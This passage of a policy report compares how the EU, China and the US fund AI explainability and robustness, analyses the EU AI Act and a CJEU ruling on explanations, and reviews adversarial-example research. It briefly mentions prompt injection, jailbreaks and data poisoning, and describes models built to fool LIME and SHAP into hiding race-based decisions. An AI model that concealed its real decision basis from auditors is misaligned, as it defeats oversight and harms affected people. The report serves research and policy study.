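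None of the three summaries contains a numerical target for explainability or robustness. *About AIXPERT*, a page by the Vector Institute, one of the project's partners, promises "measurable criteria and indicators" of trustworthiness. The public results that CORDIS lists for AIXPERT are a review of existing methods, a description of user requirements and planned trials, and a design handbook. These are sensible first steps, since the team must know what users need before it can measure whether the platform provides it, but they don't yet show that anyone makes better decisions with the platform.

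The EU also planned open innovation challenges on explainability and robustness, which might have given projects a common test. Under both versions of the call, projects are to take part in them. AI-BOOST, the project that runs the challenges, has planned seven. CORDIS reports that the first, on speeding up the development of large language models, used half of the prize money. The 2026 challenges cover generative AI for agriculture, industrial engineering, healthcare and autonomous mobility, according to Zabala Innovation, which coordinates AI-BOOST. None of these five is mainly about explainability or robustness.

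Later European funding emphasises industry more. The call *Robust and trustworthy GenerativeAI for Robotics and industrial automation* requires every proposal to show its expected effect on the competitiveness of the chosen sector. GRAIL, a project in the same field, has more than €40 million from Horizon Europe, according to Eurecat, which coordinates it. That is more than twice the total planned budget of the second "Explainable and Robust AI" call.

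### China: theory and scientific uses

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) runs a research programme on explainable and generalisable AI methods. NSFC's guide for 2026, published in Chinese, names poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data as basic scientific problems of deep learning. It also says the programme should support China's dominant position in international technological competition. The translator of NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) notes that the Chinese word for "explainable" can equally mean "interpretable".

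The programme has three core topics. The first is a mathematical theory of deep learning, including why trained networks do well on new data and when training settles on a solution. The second is new methods that combine rules with learning and need few labelled examples. The third is the use of AI in science. The programme's idea of explanation is very different from the European one. A theory of why training works could help researchers design better networks, but a refused applicant could not use it to find out why a particular network gave them a low score.

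The 2026 guide offers about five grants of roughly 2 million yuan each and about four larger ones of 3 to 5 million each. If the NSFC awards them all, the total will be 22 to 30 million yuan, or about $3 to $4 million at the March 2025 exchange rate. The 2025 plan totaled 48 to 60 million yuan, about twice as much, and included roughly 15 small exploratory grants, which the 2026 guide does not offer. These amounts cover direct costs only.

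Applicants in 2026 can choose from eleven directions, nine of which include at least one numerical target. For example, a team working on stellarators, a type of fusion reactor, has to build a database of at least 100,000 designs. A team studying the theory of training has to confirm its findings on models with at least a billion parameters. But the word "explainable" appears in only one direction, on scientific imaging, and "robust" in only one, on world models. The imaging team has to test its methods on at least three tasks, but the guide includes no measure of explainability.

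World models predict how a scene will develop so that a robot can plan its actions. The guide calls for a model that can keep generating a scene for at least 180 seconds and that breaks physical constraints, such as those on energy and collisions, no more than 5 per cent of the time. This is close to a full robustness target because it specifies what must stay stable and how much failure is tolerable. The guide also mentions rare events and distribution shift but doesn't specify which events or how large a shift.

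The guide also leaves open how to count violations. At 24 frames per second, a 180-second scene has 4,320 frames. If evaluators count frames, up to 216 of them can violate the laws of physics. If they count scenes, 95 out of 100 must have no violations, which is much harder.

Another direction covers image models for diagnosing disease from tissue slides. The team has to collect data on 500,000 patients from at least 100 centres, build a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and validate the results at 100 or more medical institutions. Testing at many sites is useful because models can lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy at a new hospital. But the guide doesn't require these institutions to be different from the ones that supplied the training data, and it sets no minimum accuracy for the institution where the model performs worst, so a team could meet every numerical requirement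 without showing that the model works at a new hospital.

One direction builds a form of robustness into the design of the network, although the guide doesn't call it that. Teams are to modify at least three common network components so that they respect geometric symmetries such as rotation and reflection. If a classifier f respects rotation, then

f(rotated x) = f(x)

for every image x and every rotation in the chosen set. A network trained on rotated pictures only learns this approximately, but here it follows from the network's structure. Developers have to choose the symmetries carefully, however, because a classifier that ignores rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. The guide asks for significantly better performance than the original components at a similar model size, tested in at least three applications.

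### The United States: AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (techniques for keeping systems within their users' intentions). DARPA runs the resulting programme, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing and standards body. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on the research problems. DARPA's guide for universities, *AI Forge*, sets out these problems.

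The guide defines interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people. The definition covers more than research on a model's internal workings and is closer to what most writers call explainability. The aim is "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that suit particular users, such as a system's operators, and help them anticipate failures. DARPA wants benchmarks based on real missions to test whether explanations do this.

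The first interpretability challenge is to produce causal explanations. Suppose an AI system flags a ship as suspicious, and an explanation tool reports that the ship's route mattered. The tool may only have found that flagged ships tend to have unusual routes. To support a causal claim, researchers would have to alter the internal mechanism that represents the route, as Anthropic's team did when it replaced Texas with California. DARPA also wants operators to be able to predict how the mechanism will behave under stress, such as when position data are faulty.

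This goes well beyond what researchers have achieved so far. Anthropic's team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts it tried, even though it had far more time and expertise than an operator would have. DARPA sets no minimum accuracy for the predictions.

Other challenges cover failures that develop over many steps, agents that use tools, and how to evaluate AI systems that do science. The guide also calls for software that generates explanations automatically, because experts cannot study every model by hand. It warns that automation may produce fluent but unfaithful accounts, so the explanations need continuous checking. DARPA's first explainability programme had no category for measuring faithfulness.

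DARPA defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance under deliberate attack by "a thinking adversary". This excludes conditions such as an unfamiliar city or thick fog, unless an opponent exploits them. The attacks include poisoned training data, AI systems that probe for weaknesses thousands of times per second, and groups of agents in which the attacker controls some members. The definition does not specify which attacks a system must withstand or how much performance it may lose.

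DARPA has instead made these gaps one of the research problems. In its challenge on credible benchmarks, it asks for a classification of attackers' actions, common measures of performance under adaptive attack, tests with realistic threat models, and ways to turn the findings of human attackers into repeatable tests. The results have to be reliable enough for officials to use when certifying systems. This is a good priority because many published defences have failed against proper attacks.

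Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) lists planned grants of $750,000 to $3 million per project, for up to one year. Researchers could build a benchmark in that time, but they would probably need longer to find out whether it predicts failures in use.

AI Forge is at an early stage. Universities had until 22 June 2026 to describe what they could contribute. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, their answers were to inform a call for short proposals and a first "Pitch Day". In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. DARPA plans to update the guide every six months, so the first revision is due around the end of 2026.

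### How much of the money goes to each goal

The most detailed estimate of the balance between the two goals comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which examined AI funding from the NSF's computing directorate between 2018 and 2022. It estimated that about 6 per cent went mainly to robustness and safety, and about 2 per cent to interpretability and explainability. Fairness also received about 2 per cent.

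For each year, the Federation searched for AI-related keywords, found about 1,000 grants, and drew a random sample of 100. It then classified the grants using their titles and abstracts and removed those that were not about AI. These percentages depend on very few grants. If all 500 grants in the five samples had been about AI and equally large, 2 per cent would be 10 grants, and the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 per cent by chance alone. For robustness, the range would be about 4 to 8 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because the usable samples were smaller and the grants differed in size.

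Robustness therefore probably received more money than interpretability, but "three times as much" is too precise. Sorting the grants also required judgement. About 18 per cent of the money went to projects with at least a partial focus on interpretability, robustness, fairness or privacy, compared with 10 to 15 per cent when the Federation counted only each project's main aim. The figures end in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and may be a poor guide to current priorities.

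Philanthropists fund similar work. Schmidt Sciences, in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, argues that companies have weak incentives to pay for basic safety research because the benefits are widely shared and may take years to appear. DARPA makes a similar argument about research for national security. The argument is only partly convincing for interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams working on it. It is more convincing for independent tests, which might make a company's product look bad.

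The Schmidt Sciences page does not give grant sizes, but the projects it lists cover both goals. Some are about defences against prompt injection or attacks that transfer between models, while others measure whether a chain of thought is faithful. One project is titled "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". Five nines normally means 99.999 per cent, or one failure in 100,000 tasks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent is this reliable, researchers would need about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure. Few research teams could run that many realistic tests, so a target this demanding can be hard to use even if everyone agrees on its meaning.

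### Broad calls or numerical goals

The table compares the three public programmes.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | People and companies in many sectors | Scientists and advanced industries | Military and intelligence staff, and officials who certify systems |
| Explainability | Accounts that are meaningful to the user | Theory of deep learning, and methods that combine rules with learning | Causal accounts that help operators predict and audit a system |
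| Robustness | Reliable operation in real conditions, with warnings at the limits | Mostly reliability on new data and obedience to physical laws | Performance under deliberate attack |
| Measures | Each project chooses | Mostly data, model size and task success | Still to be developed |
| Planned grant | €7.5 million | 2 to 5 million yuan | $750,000 to $3 million |

Broad calls make sense when technology changes quickly. The Commission dropped the first version of its call before it opened, partly because of generative AI, and could reuse most of the text. Detailed targets for image classifiers would have needed a complete rewrite. Funders may also set poor numerical targets, such as the GARD goal that even a perfect defence might have missed.

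The right numerical target also depends on the use. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages these projects, made this point in the title of a 2026 workshop, "Robust and trustworthy AI is not one-size-fits-all", according to its *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). This is a reason for projects to have different targets, but each project should still set one.

The argument for numerical targets is that without them hardly any project can fail, since a team can always report that users liked its explanations or that a model improved on some test. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) warns that overly general technical standards on robustness leave companies with too much to interpret and risk arbitrary results. Vagueness does less harm in a research call, because nobody relies on the call to decide whether a product is safe. But it has a similar effect when one project counts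 ethical concerns as robustness and another counts adaptation to new users.

The Chinese guide shows that numbers don't solve this problem if they measure the wrong thing. A funder could instead let each project choose its method but require it to state in advance its users, the conditions it covers, its baseline and what result would count as failure. An outside team could then run the test, as in DARPA's earlier programmes.

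AIXPERT could set a measurable target for its recruitment trial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that recruiters who see only an AI system's decisions notice 40 per cent of the good candidates it wrongly rejects. AIXPERT could commit to raising this to at least 55 per cent by adding explanations, without leading recruiters to overturn more correct rejections. The experiment would take time and money because it needs real recruiters and applications whose merits are already known, but a €7.5 million project should be able to afford it.

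## The EU AI Act: explanation and robustness as legal duties

The EU funds research on explanation and robustness, and also regulates them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties about both for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to fine large companies for most breaches, by up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

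### From principles to duties

The terms "explanation" and "robustness" come from earlier, voluntary documents. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One of these, "technical robustness and safety", covered resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility. Another, transparency, included explainability. The group wanted people to be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever an AI system significantly affected their lives.

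A month later, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles that also covered both goals. Under these principles, people harmed by a system's output should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Systems should work properly under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions.

The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) repeats the seven requirements from 2019 as non-binding principles. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act makes some of them binding for high-risk systems. The word "robustness" is in the title of Article 15, but "explainability" doesn't appear in Articles 13, 14 or 86, the main provisions on explanation. Those articles instead entitle particular people to particular kinds of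 information.

NIST, the US standards agency, published four voluntary principles of explainable AI in 2021. The table compares them with the closest rules in the Act.

| NIST principle | What it asks for | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Article 86, though the explanation comes from the company using the system |
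| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation | "Clear and meaningful" explanations (Article 86) and comprehensible instructions (Article 13) |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output | No explicit rule |
| Knowledge limits | The system works only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough | Instructions must describe the system's limits (Article 13), and overseers must be able to understand them (Article 14) |

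Researchers call the accuracy of an explanation faithfulness. NIST separates it from the accuracy of the decision, because a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong decision. A court would probably not accept a false explanation as "meaningful", but the Act doesn't specify how to check whether an explanation is true. NIST set no thresholds for its principles either.

### Who owes what to whom

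Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and a refused applicant is an affected person.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret and use appropriately, with instructions |
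| Article 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
| Article 15 | Provider | Everyone who depends on the system | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

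*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) traces the risk of uninterpretable output to three passages in Articles 13 and 14. All three concern the bank and its staff. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in one annex to the Act, except critical infrastructure, and doesn't cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

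The Act also doesn't make clear how much the bank has to explain. On a narrow reading, the bank could tell the applicant that the system gave a score of 35, that the minimum is 40, and that a member of staff confirmed the refusal. On a broader reading, the "main elements" of the decision include the reasons for the score. The broader reading seems better, since the narrow one gives the applicant almost nothing to dispute.

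Article 14 requires providers to enable good oversight but not to show that it happens. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's workings were less likely to correct its worst mistakes. A provider could therefore supply everything on the Article 14 list and still leave a bank's staff no better at noticing bad scores. Staff who overlook errors might need a different procedure, such as writing down their own view first, more than another explanation.

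Some of the systems discussed earlier fall outside these articles. Article 15 doesn't directly govern a car's pedestrian detector or an aircraft's collision-avoidance network, because cars and aircraft have their own safety laws. The Act amends those laws so that future rules take its requirements into account. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as large language models. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), providers of models that pose systemic risks must test them against attacks. The rules for general-purpose models don't require providers to explain individual outputs.

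### How Article 15 divides robustness

Article 15, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital that makes this level depend on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but neither passage defines the level numerically.

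Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but Article 15 puts errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and adversarial examples and poisoned training data under cybersecurity. An earlier draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required systems to "be resilient" to errors and faults. The final text requires them to be "as resilient as possible", which is more realistic.

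The rule on attacks has no such qualification. Systems "shall be resilient" against unauthorised third parties who exploit their weaknesses. A court would probably read this together with the next sentence, which requires security measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Taken literally and on its own, the rule would exclude most image classifiers and every language model.

The phrase "third parties" is also difficult to interpret. It clearly covers someone who hides instructions for an AI agent in an email, but it fits a jailbreak less well because the attacker is the user. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the duty as covering manipulation by users too, which suits the paper's purpose but goes further than the Act's wording.

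Lawyers and engineers have started to turn the article into tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests exposing a system to extreme loads, checking that somebody monitors changes in the data, and deliberately causing faults under realistic conditions. Companies can use this list to plan tests, but they still need to know which results are good enough.

### Later dates and missing standards

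Articles 13 to 15 were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, that law came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that for systems already on the market by the relevant date, a significant change in design triggers the duties, which gives a lender with an older model a reason not to redesign it.

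The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which may not cover Article 86 because it is in Chapter IX. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that applicants have no right to an explanation under the Act before December 2027.

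Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. These "harmonised" standards are meant to supply the detail the Act leaves out. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system that meets it satisfies the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

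The robustness standard is among the least advanced. DIN, the German standards body, lists it in its *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project that began on 4 August 2026, two days after companies were originally due to comply. Work on the subject started earlier, since the *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, refers to a planned joint standard on accuracy and robustness. By contrast, DIN already lists a draft of the human oversight standard from September 2026.

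The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects on which it requested standards. Explainability is not on the list, and the nearest subjects are transparency and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. That standard may help a software company write instructions for a bank, but it is less likely to help the bank decide what to tell an applicant. StandICT.eu places adversarial examples under a separate planned standard on cybersecurity.

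### What the international documents specify

The international bodies ISO and IEC have written more detailed documents on explainability and robustness, but following these documents does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks includes a part on mathematical proof and a draft part on statistical testing. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the draft for comment in December 2025. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. Its procedure is more sensible, and requires an organisation to document the conditions the system is for, the disturbances it should withstand, and a threshold for each test, with reasons. The system passes if the loss of performance is below the threshold. This procedure is close to the four-part definition of robustness that Freiesleben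 and Grote proposed.

Suppose a German speech recogniser transcribes 95 per cent of words correctly in a quiet room and 88 per cent beside a busy road. It fails if the permitted loss is 5 percentage points and passes if it is 10. The draft requires the organisation to choose the threshold before testing, so the organisation can't pick one to suit the result. But the draft doesn't specify which threshold is right, and two companies could reasonably choose different ones.

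The draft distinguishes conditions inside the intended domain from those outside it. For a recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. Testing on Austrian speakers doesn't mean that the product is for them, but it tells buyers what to expect. The draft also names four properties that organisations can test:

- **Stability:** the output stays the same under a given disturbance.
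- **Sensitivity:** the output or the system's confidence changes only within a limit.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that influenced the output are acceptable ones, in the judgement of a person who examines them.
- **Reachability:** a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can or cannot end up in specified states, such as a collision.

After release, the organisation has to keep collecting representative data and testing against the same thresholds. This fits the legal requirement for consistent performance throughout the system's life better than a single benchmark result.

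The technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, is more like a catalogue. ISO/IEC (2025) says it describes methods that can help people achieve their explainability goals. Its table of contents lists separate goals for users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people a decision affects, among others. The specification classifies explanations by audience, completeness and depth, and covers both post-hoc methods and readable models. An annex discusses limitations, which in the ISO/IEC draft include over-interpretation and excessively persuasive explanations. A company could use the specification to choose a method, but it sets no pass mark that an auditor could apply to a credit explanation.

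### A refused phone contract

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, has already ruled on what an explanation must contain under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and a person subject to one can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

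A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The phone company made the final decision, but Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

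Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. CK then tried to have that ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna declined, and the dispute reached an administrative court. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose four things:

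1. the personal data it had used
2. the mathematical formula
3. the value it gave CK for each factor
4. the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it.

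The court added that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one the agency sent her, the agency must also explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal such a secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle this conflict in advance with a general rule. The company must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Protecting the secret cannot justify refusing the person all information.

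This conflict may be smaller in practice than it looks. A formula is a poor explanation, so a company can often keep it secret and still give the customer what the law requires. The authority can use the secret material to check whether the explanation is true, which the customer could not do alone.

### Would an attribution score be enough?

The lender in the earlier credit example could tell the refused applicant that income contributed +7.5 to the score and debt −22.5. This explanation is short, names the data used, and would help the applicant notice an incorrect debt figure.

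The scores alone probably would not satisfy the ruling. They mean little unless the lender also describes the comparison group, and they don't show what would have changed the result. If the scores come from LIME and LIME approximates the model poorly, the lender has not explained the principles "actually applied".

A counterfactual, such as "debts of £12,000 would have led to approval", is closer to what the court suggested. But this one doesn't mention income, and the applicant must be able to understand which data the lender used. The safest answer would therefore list the data, describe in ordinary words how the main items affected the score, and give one or more changes that would have led to approval. An authority could check those changes by running the model. Rudin's readable models would make the rest of the answer easy to check too.

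The ruling also leaves a gap that Article 86 may partly fill. The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions people make with help from a high-risk system. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so an applicant like CK would rely on the GDPR. The CJEU has not yet said whether "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 requires as much as "meaningful information" in the GDPR.

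### Would robust accuracy be enough?

Suppose a company sells a medical device that classifies images, and reports that the classifier gets 60 per cent of test images right under a standard attack. That would match the best result on ImageNet, so the company could say it had reached the state of the art. But Article 15 refers to the device's purpose as well as the state of the art, and the best available result may still be too low for that purpose.

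Robust accuracy measures only part of what Article 15 covers. It measures accuracy on altered inputs, while the article's cybersecurity rule also covers poisoned data, tampered components and attacks that extract confidential information. The robustness rule covers errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other software. The article allows backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, so a weak classifier inside a well-designed system might comply when a stronger one without safeguards would not.

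The Act requires appropriate levels of both ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks, but doesn't say how to choose between them when increasing resistance reduces accuracy. The provider of a scanner in a locked hospital network may reasonably put ordinary accuracy first, but would then need good evidence that attackers can't reach the scanner.

Robust accuracy is therefore useful evidence for one part of Article 15 if the company states the threat model and uses adaptive attacks. The company would also need to test the system at new hospitals, where accuracy can fall without any attacker.

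### Too vague or too demanding?

In the legal literature, *Lost in Vagueness* finds that the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough. The usual reply, which the paper partly accepts, is that a law covering both credit models and medical devices has to be general, and that standards can add the detail. This argument is weaker now that the standards have missed their deadlines.

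Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. Supporters of the delay can answer that companies needed more time because they could not follow standards that did not exist. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may arrive before the robustness standard is ready.

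The two criticisms are compatible. A company that doesn't know what counts as enough to comply may spend too much on tests and lawyers, while a less careful one chooses an easy test and says it has complied.

Relying on standards also moves important decisions from elected lawmakers to technical committees. Whoever writes the robustness standard may in effect decide how many errors a hospital or a job applicant has to accept. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more open. Engineers need to design the tests, because few legislators could specify an adaptive attack, but how much failure to tolerate is partly a political question. People outside the committees can argue about a threshold only if they can see it and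 the reasons for it.

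## How explainability and robustness affect each other

Funders and lawmakers often ask for explainability and robustness together without explaining how they are related. Some researchers think the connection is very close. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) cites the idea that interpretability and resistance to adversarial examples could be two aspects of the same property. If so, developers who achieved one would get much of the other without extra work. The evidence concerns several separate links, some much stronger than others.

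### Robust training and readable gradients

Input gradients show how a tiny change in each pixel would affect a model's loss. For an ordinary image classifier, a picture of these gradients looks like static. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that after adversarial training, the gradients follow visible features such as edges. They rescaled and clipped the values for display but did no other processing.

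A linear model suggests why this happens. The gradient of its score is its list of weights, and an attacker can exploit many tiny weights at once. In a linear model that told handwritten 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the answer, but adversarial training gave them none.

Tsipras and colleagues judged the gradients by eye and called these experiments "only exploratory". *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on this kind of visual inspection, and that proper tests would need human subjects. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead used an automatic measure, comparing gradients with estimates of which changes would make an image more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to a point and then fell, so the most robust models did not have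 the most readable gradients.

Training classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception also made them significantly more robust to attack (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*). *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) found readable gradients in adversarially trained models that label each part of a picture, so this effect of adversarial training is not limited to classifiers.

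The readable gradients of an adversarially trained model are no more faithful than the noisy gradients of an ordinary one, because both correctly measure how their own model responds to tiny changes in the input. Adversarial training produces a different model, which is easier to explain but usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier therefore cannot explain that classifier's past decisions by training a robust one.

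### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The noisy gradients may reflect something real in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. For a task with two answers, y = +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if

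E[y × f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

where E is the average over the data and δ is any change the attacker may make. A feature that passes only the first test is useful but not robust.

Their main experiment tests whether such features are enough to recognise new pictures:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another category, such as "cat".
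2. Alter the picture very slightly so that an ordinary model answers "cat".
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new model on the results, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

When the training labels were chosen at random, the new model classified 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, all the pictures in a given category got the same wrong label. A model that learned what dogs look like from these pictures would mislabel every real dog, yet accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The tiny alterations must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

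If a model recognises cats partly by a pattern that people cannot see, an explanation that mentions only whiskers is incomplete, and one that includes the pattern means nothing to the user. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while models rely on such patterns.

One objection is that the alterations may have added traces of visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found a small effect of this kind in the random version. This effect can hardly explain the result in the harder version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. A second objection is that some adversarial examples do not involve useful features. Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new model could not learn to classify ordinary pictures, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs",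 meaning blind spots in one set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

Other critics question what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, models should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. If that is right, there may be more hope for faithful explanations than Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

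### Fragile and manipulated explanations

Explanations can lack robustness too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) writes the measure as

L(x₀) = max over nearby x of ‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

where E(x) is now the list of contribution scores for input x. A low value means a stable explanation. If raising an applicant's income by £100 changes its contribution from +7.5 to +1.5, the explanation moves 6 points for £100, which most applicants would find hard to accept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no general limit because what is reasonable depends on the use.

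In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the changes and the model's answers stayed the same. With random noise alone, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three attribution methods tested. Changes designed to alter the explanation had a larger effect. In one case, the classifier still recognised a truck, but the explanation highlighted a cloud above it. A doctor who used such an explanation to decide where to take a biopsy could be badly misled.

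A dishonest developer can also manipulate explanations through the model itself. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of a real case, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can treat these variations differently from real cases. The paper's models were designed to decide real cases by race or gender alone. In the LIME tests, they matched the decisions of an openly biased model in every case, but LIME ranked an innocuous feature first in 91 to 100 per cent of cases. SHAP was harder to fool but still often failed to rank race or gender first. As with the hiring model discussed earlier, comparing the decisions for real men and women would have revealed the bias directly.

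### When an unstable explanation is still faithful

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that each attribution map in their experiments correctly described the network's sensitivity at its own input. The maps differed because that sensitivity changes abruptly from one input to another.

Suppose a lender computes one risk score from an applicant's debts and another from their income, and uses the higher one. If the debt score is 51 and the income score is 50, the overall risk is 51 and only debt matters. If the scores are swapped, the overall risk is still 51, but only income matters. The gradient is correct in both cases, but it changes completely while the output stays the same.

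The gradient is correct only for very small changes, though. In the first case, going by the gradient, cutting the debt score by 5 would cut the overall risk by 5, but the income score would then determine the risk, which would fall by only 1. This fits a theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019): if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, somewhere nearby it must poorly predict the effects of the changes people care about. The applicant probably wants to know about larger changes, so for that purpose the instability is a real fault.

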